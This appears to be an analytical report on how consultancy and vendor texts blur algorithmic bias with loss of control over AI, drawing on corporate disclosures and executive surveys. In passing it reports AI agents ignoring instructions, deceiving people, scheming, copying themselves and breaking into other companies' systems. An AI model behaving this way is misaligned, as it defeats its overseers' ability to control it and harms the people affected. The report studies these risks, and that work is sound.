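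One of Korinek and Balwit's examples is nearly the same as the firm's. A developer called Ted wants a résumé screener without racial bias, so he leaves race out of the data. The software picks up the bias anyway through names, addresses and schools. They class this as a failure of direct alignment because Ted didn't get what he wanted.

Korinek and Balwit give another example with two endings. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it makes them more politically polarised. In one version Mark is dismayed, and Korinek and Balwit count this as a failure of direct alignment. In the other he finds out but is indifferent and does not change course, which they count as a failure of social alignment. The software and the harm are the same in both versions, but what Mark wanted is different.

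Hiring works the same way. The firm and the employer who prefers men have identical shortlists, but only the firm's tool is failing to do what its user wants. Better control would help the firm, but it would make things worse for women who apply to the other employer, because his tool would discriminate more reliably. They need a government or a court that can overrule him. Korinek and Balwit treat social alignment as largely a matter of governance because it usually involves a conflict between what one person wants and what is good for everyone else.

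Calling both cases "misalignment" hides this conflict. Bristow and colleagues similarly find the word euphemistic for biased automated decisions that affect someone's hiring prospects, credit score or criminal record.

### Whether the system resists

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish two kinds of system. They call a system "strongly strategic" if it might rewrite its own goal, alter its hardware or manipulate people, and associate such systems with the literature on superintelligence. A "weakly strategic" system is one whose stated goal merely differs from what people want. They describe this second kind as playing a game against its designers, because when either side does well by its own standard, the other does somewhat worse.

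On that definition, every biased hiring tool is weakly strategic. That seems a generous use of "strategic" for a program that ranks résumés and behaves no differently when an engineer opens its code. Still, the distinction is sound and roughly fits the hiring example. Bias requires only a difference in goals, while loss of control also requires either a system that obstructs attempts to remove that difference or people who have become too dependent on the system to intervene.

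Even the agent that ignored an instruction is a mild case. Someone at the firm can presumably revoke the agent's access to the email system, so this falls well short of loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it. Whether such a failure becomes serious depends on what else the agent can do.

### Whether anyone can undo the harm

The firm can repair part of the damage from its biased tool. If it notices in time, it can run the shortlist again and invite 40 more women. If it notices two years later, it can compensate the women, but it can't give them back two years of their careers. Discrimination is sometimes irreversible for the person who suffers it, so reversibility separates the two problems less clearly than resistance does.

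A society can repeal a rule, retire a tool and train a better one as long as its people have the power to do so. A permanent loss of control would take away that power. Bristow and colleagues think the two research communities share a worry that design flaws people build into the technology now will be harder to reverse later. If thousands of employers come to rely on one biased model, replacing it will be expensive but still possible, unless something prevents them from doing so.

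### Critical bridging

Few researchers work on both problems in the same paper. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers available by July 2025. Of these, 1,775 came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the other 1,780 were AI safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

A language model read the papers and gave each one two scores from 1 to 4. The score for engagement measures how seriously a paper discusses the other field's positions. The score for integration measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 or 4 as high, which produces four groups:

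| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

(They could not get the full text of the remaining 19.)

The 95.4% figure makes the two fields look more hostile to each other than they are. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers refer to the other field at least once, though usually in passing. Many of the rest have no reason to, since a study of how robots explore a maze doesn't need to cover employment law.

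The scores are also less certain than their precision suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand and at first agreed with the model only modestly, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final figures are not an independent check. Still, only a very large error would change the overall picture, which is consistent with Roytburg and Miller's finding that researchers in the two fields seldom write together.

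In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers on AI safety and ethics and found that those with technical specialities collaborated less across disciplines. Most participants joined the survey through a conference that brings the two fields together, so researchers elsewhere may well collaborate even less.

Despite this distance, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the fields share a good deal of subject matter. Both worry about unreliable benchmarks, results that others cannot reproduce, and systems that nobody can explain. On explanation, ethics researchers tend to ask whether a rejected applicant gets one she can use, while safety researchers look inside a model to monitor and control it. Both fields think governance is inadequate, though ethics papers are more concerned with who is liable and safety papers with whether a system stays reliable.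 These groupings are rough because one person sorted the papers from their titles and abstracts, and no second person checked the sorting.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend "critical bridging," which means mapping where the two fields disagree and looking in good faith for problems they can work on together, without suppressing the disagreements that remain. They argue only for bridging the fields' problems and leave open whether the communities or their philosophies should come together. They also accept that ignoring or attacking the other field may sometimes be the better choice.

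The two fields have their biggest opportunity to connect on the question of what a test of an AI system can prove. About three-quarters of the papers outside the disengaged group, in both fields, address it. The argument about stand-ins applies here too, because a benchmark is a stand-in for how a system will behave in the world. The fields could also connect on safeguards that conflict. Some methods for making language models less toxic have also biased them against marginalised groups, and researchers who treated toxicity and bias as one problem would have no reason to look for that effect.

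They also raise the open question of whether researchers could place today's bias and a future loss of control on one continuum, as forms of unequal power and lost human agency. The continuum fits the case of the rejected applicant, who has no say in how the tool works. But the case of the employer who prefers men would fall near the bad end even though he fully controls his tool, so the continuum seems to measure the power of some people over others better than the power of machines over people.

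Merged accounts are almost the opposite of critical bridging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored only research papers, but on their scales Grunitz's article would probably count as disengaged. It covers both subjects but doesn't mention that researchers disagree about them or show how one problem is also the other. PwC's lists present the two risks separately, which is closer to compartmentalised coexistence. Of the business texts, IBM's explainer on superalignment comes closest to bridging, with its remark about hard-to-find bias.

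When writing leaves out the differences between bias and loss of control, people may run the wrong test. Jha and colleagues agree that some measures, such as filtering training data, can serve both purposes. But they warn that someone worried about discrimination could end up with an audit of whether a model can copy itself, and someone worried about a takeover could end up with an audit of demographic bias. The firm with 2,000 applicants needs to compare its selection rates across demographic groups and, if its tool can act on its own, also test whether it can stop the tool.

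## What do the writers gain by joining the two?

The writers probably gain a better sales pitch. A firm that offers bias tests and governance software looks more important if it also warns about AI that nobody can stop. It can also sell one package to one buyer, support an alarming scenario with real cases, and use language that people with different worries can all accept. Consultancies and vendors are open about wanting to sell these services, but it is much harder to show that joining the two risks brings them extra business, because that would take sales tests or internal documents, which firms seldom publish.

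### From "rogue" AI to the contact details

PwC's undated page on responsible AI opens with an estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. PwC then warns of "great risk" and asks readers whether their algorithms match their values and what happens to their brand if they can't explain how their AI works. Next it lists the risks, including "rogue" and "malevolent" AI, and introduces its Responsible AI Toolkit, which it promises to tailor to each client. The page ends with an invitation to get in touch.

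PwC warns about both bias and malevolent AI, but its toolkit mostly helps with bias. A bank worried about biased loans could use much of it, since PwC offers to explain individual decisions, help a company notice and correct bias, and monitor its models over the long term. If the bank were worried about malevolent AI, it would get little beyond the checks on whether a system behaves as intended. PwC never claims that the toolkit would stop malevolent AI, but it offers no other remedy.

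Jonker and Gomstyn take longer to reach the products in their explainer for IBM. They go from the paperclip maker to alignment methods, including one from IBM's research laboratory, and then to AI governance, which they illustrate with automated monitoring, audit trails and performance alerts. At the bottom, IBM advertises watsonx.governance, its software for managing AI, and consultants who can prepare a client for the European Union's AI Act. These tools and services could well help with a biased hiring tool. But Jonker and Gomstyn report that human feedback will probably not be enough to align much more advanced systems, so readers have little reason to think performance alerts would be.

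The order of both pages fits the idea that a grave danger makes an ordinary service seem more urgent. This evidence is only circumstantial, though, and other PwC pages sell services without mentioning a grave danger. PwC's Irish firm sells the toolkit by asking whether a client's AI makes accurate, "bias-aware" decisions and respects privacy, and it doesn't mention rogue AI. PwC UK sells assurance, which means checking an AI system and reporting whether it deserves trust, as a way to overcome hesitation. Marc Bena, chief technology officer of its audit business, says that companies develop new AI products but are "hesitant about 'pressing go'", and that an independent check can give them the confidence to continue.

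These sellers need clients who are worried enough about AI to pay for supervision but not so worried that they give it up. A client who believed that AI might turn malevolent could decide not to use any, and would not need PwC to check it. This may be why reassurance is so common in the advertising. KPMG promises to expose risks without "compromising on innovation", according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), and a Deloitte executive promises governance that "enables innovation instead of blocking it".

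### One supplier for both risks

A large company usually handles discrimination complaints and computer security in different departments, with different budgets. The terms "responsible AI" and "AI governance" cover both, so a supplier can offer one committee a single contract. In August 2026 Deloitte expanded its service for AI controls and assurance. *Deloitte rolls out new AI controls and assurance offering for enterprise use* (Umesh, 2026) describes the service as combining governance, controls and risk management over the whole life of an AI system. IBM advertises a "single portfolio" for directing, managing and monitoring AI.

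Joining the two does offer some convenience. Whether a company wants to test its hiring tool for bias or limit what its AI agents can do, it needs a list of its AI systems and somebody responsible for each one, and buying that twice would be wasteful. But the two problems require different tests, and a company with a single contract may assume that it has paid for both.

The accountancy firms also have good reasons to look for new services. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) reported that companies were pressing Accenture and the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) for savings. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC had told the Financial Times they were preparing to launch AI assurance services. The firms hoped to repeat the profits they had made from auditing companies' ESG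 (environmental, social and governance) figures. ESG is another heading that covers very different subjects, from carbon emissions to directors' pay, so the accountants had recently learned that they could sell checks on a mixed list of subjects.

### How big is the market?

Market estimates vary enormously. The research firm Gartner has published two forecasts for AI governance in 2026, one in February in *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) and the other in August, when it forecast the whole market for "securing AI" (Gartner, 2026). The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers the British market, and *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites an earlier British projection and a separate study of the world market.

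| Source | What it covers | Size | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gartner, February 2026 | AI governance | $492 million in 2026 | Over $1 billion by 2030 |
| Gartner, August 2026 | AI governance platforms | $275 million in 2026 | $462 million in 2027 |
| Gartner, August 2026 | All of "securing AI" | $2.8 billion in 2026 | $4.8 billion in 2027 |
| UK government, 2025 | AI assurance in Britain | £1.01 billion in 2024 | Over £18.8 billion by 2035, if barriers to AI adoption fall |
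| British study cited in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* | AI assurance in Britain | £1.01 billion in 2024 | Over £6.5 billion by 2035 |
| Independent study cited in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* | AI assurance worldwide | $1.63 billion in 2023 | $276 billion by 2030 |

The last forecast would require the market to more than double every year for seven years. The figures are also inconsistent. Britain's £1.01 billion was roughly $1.3 billion, which would have been most of the world market. That is hard to believe unless the two studies counted different things. Gartner's August figure for governance platforms is little more than half of its February figure for the same year, perhaps because Gartner used a narrower definition in August.

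Gartner's August forecast is some evidence against a single budget. It counts governance platforms separately from software that protects AI applications or controls how AI is used, and the platforms account for only about a tenth of the total. But companies may not divide their spending the way an analyst does. None of the forecasts separates spending on bias from spending on loss of control.

Gartner attributes the demand largely to regulation, which it expects to reach 75% of the world's economies by 2030. Much of the demand may therefore have little to do with fear. The UK government has also promised to "drive demand" for AI assurance, with an online platform where companies can find tools and services. Its roadmap counts bias audits as part of this market and includes an £11 million fund for new ways to deal with the risks of "high-capability AI systems". The government earns no consulting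 fees, but it too has put ordinary and advanced risks under one heading. It does, however, want the industry to grow.

The UK government admits that the quality of the services on sale is "currently unclear". It cites a report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could cause harm. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* cites a survey in which only 37% of self-described practitioners of algorithmic auditing had ever taken part in an audit. Buyers who can't easily tell a good audit from a bad one presumably rely more on the seller's description, and an impressive list of dangers could help persuade them.

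### Real cases and enormous stakes

Writers who discuss both bias and loss of control can reach executives who might ignore one of the two on its own. An executive can dismiss the paperclip maker as science fiction but not a lawsuit over hiring software. Another may see biased software as a routine legal matter and pay attention only when someone mentions the end of life on earth. Grunitz's article on the control problem combines the two topics, using discrimination as its real-world example.

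That is evidence of how Grunitz built the article, but it doesn't establish why. The combination could also backfire, because a reader who finds talk of extinction ridiculous may take the bias less seriously too.

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 offer a way to test this incentive. Writers who want to warn about loss of control now have real cases to cite, so they should have less need to bring in bias. Nadella's October essay fits this prediction, because he built his argument on a comparison between AI models and company insiders. But one essay proves very little, and a proper test would require counting how often business texts joined the two risks before and after that summer.

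### Values that customers will pay for

The BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's think tank, is the most explicit about money. It begins with the possibility that AI systems will be "unpredictable, offensive, even dangerous", then calls the values behind their behaviour "critical product features" that will affect market acceptance, then market share, and ultimately a company's survival. Fairness and safety become features that buyers can compare, like speed and accuracy, so it is natural to discuss a biased product and a dangerous one together.

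This is the best documented of the incentives because the authors state it themselves. But the competitive advantage they describe would go to companies that make AI products, while BCG earns its money by advising them. That advantage is also a forecast, and they give no sales figures to support it.

A market in values works best when the customer is the person at risk. Someone who buys a home robot will probably pay for one that doesn't injure children. But employers buy hiring tools, and the women a biased tool marks down have no say in the purchase. An employer who prefers men might even pay less for a fair tool. A complete loss of control would also harm people who had never bought the product. Selling values as features therefore works much better for preventing offensive chatbots than for preventing algorithmic bias or loss of control, the two problems that merged texts join.

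For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed "ethics owners", employees responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley firms. They argued that such work tends to absorb the industry's own assumptions, including its faith in technical solutions and the market. Such a company is more likely to address a problem that fits into a toolkit than one that might require it to sell less. This could encourage people to describe both bias and loss of control as problems a product can fix.

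Seele and Schultz use a harsher term, machinewashing, in *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (2022). It means misleading people about the ethics of AI, as greenwashing misleads them about the environment, and it can include omissions. The PwC and IBM pages are borderline cases at most, since neither company says its products would prevent a takeover. Whether the pages mislead depends largely on what customers think they are buying, which a survey could find out.

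### Words that suit everyone

If a supplier promises AI that is "aligned with human values", a company's lawyer may read this as a promise about discrimination, while its head of security reads it as one about rogue agents. Both can approve the contract without discussing what they think the phrase means.

Eisenberg, a communication scholar, described the advantages of such wording in 1984. He argued that clarity is neither the norm in organisations nor a sensible standard for judging them, because their members have many goals that often conflict. He said that strategic ambiguity, as he called it, promotes "unified diversity", in which people can support the same statement for different reasons. He said it also helps to preserve privileged positions. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) describe research that treats vague goals as a resource where people have different aims. They also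 describe an opposing view that ambiguity makes it hard to act together, partly because nobody knows what to fix.

The seller also benefits because an ambiguous statement is easier to deny, as *They are always ambiguous when they don't know* (2023) notes. A supplier that promised "responsible AI" can say after an accident that it never promised to prevent that particular failure. But the article's full title, "They are always ambiguous when they don't know how it will turn out", suggests a simpler reason for vagueness. Many business writers may be vague about loss of control because they are unsure what it would involve, and researchers don't agree on a definition either.

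This research is about organisations in general. It makes the incentive plausible, but it can't show that any particular writer of a merged text chose a broad word deliberately.

### Management fashions

Research on management fashion helps explain how consultancies create demand. *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) defines such a fashion as a fairly short-lived collective belief that a technique is at the forefront of management progress. Consultancies, management gurus, business publishers and business schools spread these beliefs. They race to sense what managers are beginning to want, describe it as the latest advance, and get that description to managers before their competitors do.

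Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a meeting in which workers discuss how to improve a product. Nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting quality circles between 1980 and 1982. The number of articles about them rose quickly, began to fall after 1983 and was back to its old level by 1986. By 1987, according to a survey he cites, more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that had adopted them in the 1980s had dropped them.

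Abrahamson argues that investors and employees expect managers to run a company rationally and keep improving it, but that it is often unclear how to do either. Adopting a well-regarded technique at least makes managers look rational and up to date. An AI governance programme could do the same for a board whose members can't judge the risks of algorithmic bias or loss of control.

Other researchers put more weight on persuasion. Kieser's *Rhetoric and Myth in Management Fashion* calls rhetoric the main fabric of these fashions. *Consultants as Agents of Anxiety and Providers of Managerial Control* (Ernst and Kieser, 2002) argues that managers hire consultants to feel in control, but that consultants also introduce new ideas that redefine what the managers should worry about. The feeling of control doesn't last, so the managers hire them again. Loss of control over AI would suit this cycle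 unusually well, because no audit could prove that the danger had permanently passed. But *The Uncertain Management Consulting Services Client* (Pemer and Werr, 2013) cites the common view that consultants reduce uncertainty, for example by simplifying reality. A merged text could both add a frightening risk to a manager's list and offer a simple way to think about the whole list.

In a reply later that year, *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths*, Abrahamson (1996) wrote that readers who congratulated him on exposing unethical consultants had missed the point of his theory. Managers also follow fashions to learn how to respond to real changes in technology and the economy. AI is clearly a change of this kind.

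Strang, David and Akhlaghpour go further in the consultants' defence in *Coevolution in Management Fashion*. In their computer model, consultants and companies both have limited understanding and copy their most successful peers. They deliberately depart from the idea that consultants are "rhetorical wizards" who engineer each fashion. On this view, a consultancy might put rogue AI on its list simply because a successful competitor had done so.

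### Lists, simplification and copying

Some texts that join algorithmic bias and loss of control need no commercial explanation. A risk register is a company's list of what might go wrong. PwC's list also includes job losses, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power in a few companies, and a consultant who left out loss of control could look careless. This is a good explanation for texts that only list the two risks together, but it doesn't explain why some present one as an example of the other.

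Writers also have to simplify. Jonker is a staff editor and Gomstyn a staff writer at IBM Think. Their page covers a large and disputed field for readers who may know nothing about it, and "misaligned" is a convenient word for that. IBM's other explainers sort the same risks differently, which looks more like writers simplifying each page separately than like a coordinated sales campaign.

Some of the merger came directly from researchers. Jonker and Gomstyn credit their four principles of alignment to the survey by Ji and colleagues, which had put controllability and ethicality under one heading. But the survey appeared in 2023, so it can't have inspired Brahm's list at Bain in 2018 or the PwC scheme of about 2019. Those writers may have copied from other sources or from one another.

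### How to tell motive from habit

Internal documents would be the most direct evidence of motive. A marketing brief might ask a writer to mention extinction shortly before the product, or an editor's notes might show that the paperclip maker came from a survey and nobody thought about sales. Website tests would be nearly as good. Companies often show visitors different versions of a page and keep the one that brings in more enquiries. If IBM had tested its explainer with and without existential risk and kept the more frightening version because it brought in more enquiries, there would be little doubt about the motive.

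Outsiders could study the timing of texts on AI risk. *Management fashion* (Abrahamson and Fairchild, 1999) did this for quality circles, tracing when different kinds of promoters began, continued and stopped promoting them. If sales are the main reason, warnings about loss of control should appear on a vendor's website around the time it launches a product or service. If copying is the main reason, they should appear after a popular book or survey and repeat its examples and even its mistakes.

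Comparing vendors with writers who have nothing to sell would also help. The survey by Ji and colleagues and the British roadmap show that writers can group the two kinds of risk without a consultancy's help, but a few examples can't show how often this happens. If universities and public agencies merged the risks as often as vendors do, the sales explanation would look weak.

At present, habit seems enough to explain the long lists, while the wish to sell explains why products appear below the explainers. Both can also contribute to the same page. A writer may copy the merger without meaning to sell anything, and the company may keep the page because it attracts customers, without anyone knowing which paragraph attracted them. PwC could fairly easily test whether mentioning rogue AI attracts customers, since it already advertises its toolkit with and without mentioning it and could compare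 the number of enquiries from each page.

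## What do executives understand of the two risks?

Large companies publicly acknowledge algorithmic bias far more often than loss of control. What their executives understand about either risk is much less certain, because the evidence is indirect and comes from company statements and surveys of executives. No known study has tested what executives understand after reading a text that merges the two risks, so the evidence can't prove that such texts shaped anyone's thinking.

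### What the largest companies acknowledge

The most detailed figures come from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). *Unmitigated?* examined the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company as well as sustainability reports, AI principles and corporate policies. A keyword search found the passages about AI, a language model sorted them into 24 types of risk, and a person then decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't describe any response.

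Of the 100 largest companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination, more than any other risk, and 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The list of 24 risks has no entry called loss of control, but covers the subject under three others: misalignment (AI acting against human goals or values), loss of human agency (people handing key decisions to AI, or AI reducing their control), and dangerous capabilities (such as AI deceiving people or copying itself).

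| Risk | 100 largest companies | 13 developers of general-purpose AI among them | Experts' estimate of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | 41% | 85% | 39.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 62% | 50.0% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 15% | 36.4% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 31% | 53.9% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 15% | 39.3% |

The last column comes from a companion study, in which 272 experts on AI risk judged how likely each risk was to do great harm if companies and governments took no new precautions. A harm could count as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or damaged something like democratic norms on the scale of a civilisation, so discrimination could qualify without causing any deaths. The experts thought discrimination and misalignment almost equally likely to do severe or catastrophic harm, but about twenty times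 as many companies acknowledged the risk of discrimination as the risk of misalignment.

This mismatch held across the risks as a whole. The rank correlation between the experts' estimates and the share of companies acknowledging each risk was −0.16, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The margin of error ran from −0.54 to 0.28, so there may be a weak relationship in either direction, but a strong positive one is unlikely. Companies were somewhat better at recognising the risks that the experts thought their own industry was vulnerable to.

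A soft-drinks company has little reason to write about misalignment, so the 13 companies that develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, are a fairer test. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment. The experts had rated such developers' responsibility for dealing with misalignment at 4.9 out of 5, slightly above the 4.6 for discrimination.

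Splitting loss of control into three entries exaggerates the gap a little, because a company that wrote about it might be listed under only one. But the examples Saeri and colleagues publish show that both companies listed under misalignment are also listed under one of the other two, so at most eight of the 100 companies, and six of the 13 developers, acknowledged any of the three.

Some of those acknowledgements are also very mild. Salesforce appears under loss of human agency because it worried that its AI might send emails that a sales manager had not reviewed. A lack of human review is a much milder problem than a machine that its makers cannot stop.

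Only two companies, Alphabet and IBM, acknowledged misalignment. Alphabet wrote in Google's May 2024 safety framework that protection against systems "acting adversarially against humans" might require additions to the framework. IBM's guide to AI agents lists five ways in which an agent's actions can be misaligned. One is choosing tools or resources "in a biased way", and the next is using deceptive tactics and developing a capacity for scheming. IBM may have meant a preference for the wrong software rather than discrimination against people, but its guide still puts bias and scheming under one heading, much as Jonker and Gomstyn did in their IBM explainer.

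The sample omits OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because Saeri and colleagues chose companies by stock-market value, and these three were privately owned. Anthropic, at least, has written a good deal about losing control of AI. But even if all three had been included and had acknowledged misalignment, the total would have been five developers out of 16, still well under half.

The search also ended in February 2026, months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Saeri and colleagues invited corrections in June, but only 16 companies responded. Later statements may be more forthcoming. The researchers left out marketing and advice to other companies, such as a consultancy's page about rogue AI, so the figures cover only what companies say about their own risks.

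Of the 1,000 largest companies, an estimated 18.5% acknowledged the risk of discrimination and 0.2% the risk of misalignment. The 0.2% figure means that none of the 100 companies drawn at random had mentioned misalignment.

### What companies tell investors

Two other studies cover many more companies but only one kind of document. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of the annual reports (10-Ks) that American securities law requires of public companies. Each report has a section on the most significant risks to the company or its shares. The proportion of companies mentioning AI in that section rose from 4% for 2020 to over 43% for 2024.

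Most of what the companies disclosed about AI risk concerned their own interests. The researchers read the relevant sentences from 50 companies' filings and sorted them by subject. They chose the ten largest American technology companies, 20 companies at random, and 20 that had mentioned AI for the first time, purely as a risk. On average, a filing had 11 sentences about legal risks such as new regulation and copyright, eight about competition, and five about risks to society, most often cyberattacks, fraud and breaches of privacy.

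In both the technology sample and the general random sample, about 30% of companies mentioned discrimination or toxic content. The researchers classed no sentence from any of the 50 companies as being about AI that pursues its own goals or about dangerous capabilities.

The wording of the filings suggests that companies mention bias because addressing it costs them money. Cognizant, a technology services company, told investors that testing AI for "security, accuracy, bias, and other variables" could be costly and might reduce its profit margins. It was warning about the expense of preventing bias, not the harm a biased system might do to people. Meta said that it might lack "control over" what third parties do with AI, which is unrelated to whether anyone can stop a machine.

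Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, did something similar for Britain with 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. They found AI risk in 2.8% of the reports published in 2020 and 41.2% of those from 2025. They also had a language model rate how informative each passage was. "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" would count as moderate, because it identifies a risk but doesn't explain how the harm would occur or what the company is doing about it. A substantive passage would explain the risk and name specific measures, such as a £5 million budget to bring three systems into line with the EU's AI Act. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports reached that standard. Most of the reports that mentioned AI risk were rated moderate, so they identified a risk but gave a reader little idea of what the company understood about it.

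The British study is less useful for comparing the two risks because none of its categories is specific to either. Jaworski and Sutton sorted the passages into ten categories and put bias under "reputational and ethical" risks, together with loss of trust and human rights. That category appeared in 15.9% of the 2025 reports. No category covers loss of control, so a warning about a system nobody could stop would probably have gone under "operational and technical" risks, with inaccurate software and employees' unauthorised use of chatbots.

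Before settling on these categories, the researchers had the model generate its own labels for 96 passages about AI risk, and every theme fitted into the ten. Loss of control evidently wasn't a prominent theme, though a brief mention of it could have been counted under one of the broader categories. The sorting was also rough. The average overlap between the model's choice of categories and a human reader's was 0.33, where 1 would have meant identical choices.

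### What executives answer in surveys

Surveys give a more direct view of what executives think, because respondents can answer anonymously and no lawyer edits their replies. In March and April 2025, EY (2025) surveyed 975 top executives in 21 countries. All had some responsibility for AI and worked at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. A third said their organisations had strong controls for fairness and bias in AI, but only 18% of the chief executives said so.

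The chief executives were also more worried. On average, 38% expressed concern about the principles of responsible AI, compared with 23% to 28% in the other roles. In a separate EY study, 53% of consumers did. The chief executives may know more than their colleagues about their companies' weaknesses, or less about the existing controls. The survey doesn't establish which group was right.

It does contain a hint that some companies know little about newer systems. While 76% were using AI agents or planned to within a year, only 56% were familiar with the risks. But "the risks" of agents could mean anything from a wrong invoice to a system that resists being shut down.

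The survey results lost the distinction between bias and other AI risks when they reached the press. Jad Shimaly, a managing partner at EY, told Euronews that one in five chief executives thought they had "AI risk under control", compared with a third of their colleagues (Brown and Walsh, *C-suite overconfidence in AI could prove bad for business, says survey*). Those proportions match the ones EY had published for fairness and bias. Shimaly may have had another average from the survey in mind. If he didn't, he had turned a finding about bias controls into one about control of AI risk in general, probably without noticing.

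In its second survey that year, conducted in the summer, EY (2025) again questioned 975 executives and asked them to choose the appropriate controls for five AI-related risks. According to the press release, "only 12%" on average answered correctly. EY's fuller account, *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, explains that 12% got all five right, which is much less alarming.

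Suppose that an executive has the same chance *p* of answering each question correctly, and that the answers are independent. The chance of a perfect score is then *p*⁵. For this to be 12%, *p* must be about 0.65, so a group that scored 12% on EY's measure could have answered almost two-thirds of the questions correctly. The same calculation for each role gives:

| Role | All five right, according to EY | Share of single answers right, if independent |
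| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief information and technology officers | About 25% | 76% |
| Chief AI and digital officers | 15% | 68% |
| All respondents | 12% | 65% |
| Chief risk officers | 11% | 64% |
| Chief executives and chief operating officers | 6% | 57% |
| Chief marketing officers | 3% | 50% |

The right-hand column is only an illustration, because it assumes that each answer is independent, and somebody who knows one answer is more likely to know the next. Without that assumption, the overall share of correct answers could be anywhere from 12%, if everyone who made a mistake got all five wrong, to 82%, if they each missed just one. The ranking of the roles is more informative. The people closest to the technology did best, and chief risk officers, whom EY considers ultimately responsible for AI risks, did no better than average.

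EY does not name the five risks or the correct controls in its account of the exam, so readers cannot tell whether any executive confused a bias audit with a way of stopping a runaway system. EY also has an interest in the result because it sells advice on responsible AI, and it recommends "targeted training" for executives. The exam format would still be good for studying merged accounts. Researchers could show some executives a text that equates the two risks and others a text that separates them, then ask both groups which controls suit a biased hiring tool and which suit an agent that ignores instructions.

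Other surveys don't separate the two risks. In the World Economic Forum's Global Risks survey, leaders and experts judge a long list of dangers, but AI's adverse outcomes are a single item. Someone worried about biased loans and someone worried about an AI takeover would have to rate the same item. Deloitte's 2021 survey did list biased decisions and rogue agents separately.

### Anthropic's warnings to shareholders

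Loss of control appears in a corporate filing when it could damage the company's own business. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document an American company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that 93 of its 335 pages were about risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing.

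Anthropic wrote that AI systems with more autonomy and less human oversight might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". This describes loss of control, and the passage Ortutay quotes doesn't use a biased algorithm as an example. Anthropic also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. These passages don't settle whether Anthropic lists discrimination as a separate risk factor elsewhere in the 93 pages, but they show that it could present loss of control as relevant to a business without bringing up bias.

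Anthropic's S-1 filing is less outspoken than the headlines about it. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read it closely and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment issues as "prosaic", meaning ordinary problems of the trade. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company wanted a grand mission but also wanted to sound like a normal company. Even Anthropic, the most worried of the large developers, may have toned down the subject for investors.

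A more basic limit is that an S-1 is meant to inform investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. He is right that an S-1 is a poor guide to public danger. Anthropic's warning about harmful autonomous systems belongs in the filing because an accident, even at a competitor, could hurt its business.

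### Bias management or legal liability?

Merged accounts could have produced this pattern by leading executives to think of control as bias management. An executive who had read Grunitz's article on the control problem might conclude that a company with a bias audit has dealt with that problem too, and would then see no reason to mention loss of control separately. IBM's list of misaligned actions and Shimaly's remark to Euronews fit this explanation, because both show people in business moving easily between the two subjects. But these are only two examples, and neither comes from an executive known to have read a merged account.

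This explanation is also hard to reconcile with how rarely companies mention loss of control. Merged accounts such as PwC's list and Grunitz's article feature that danger prominently. If executives were repeating these texts, their companies' documents should mention both risks. Instead, the documents mention discrimination mostly alongside cyberattacks, fraud and privacy.

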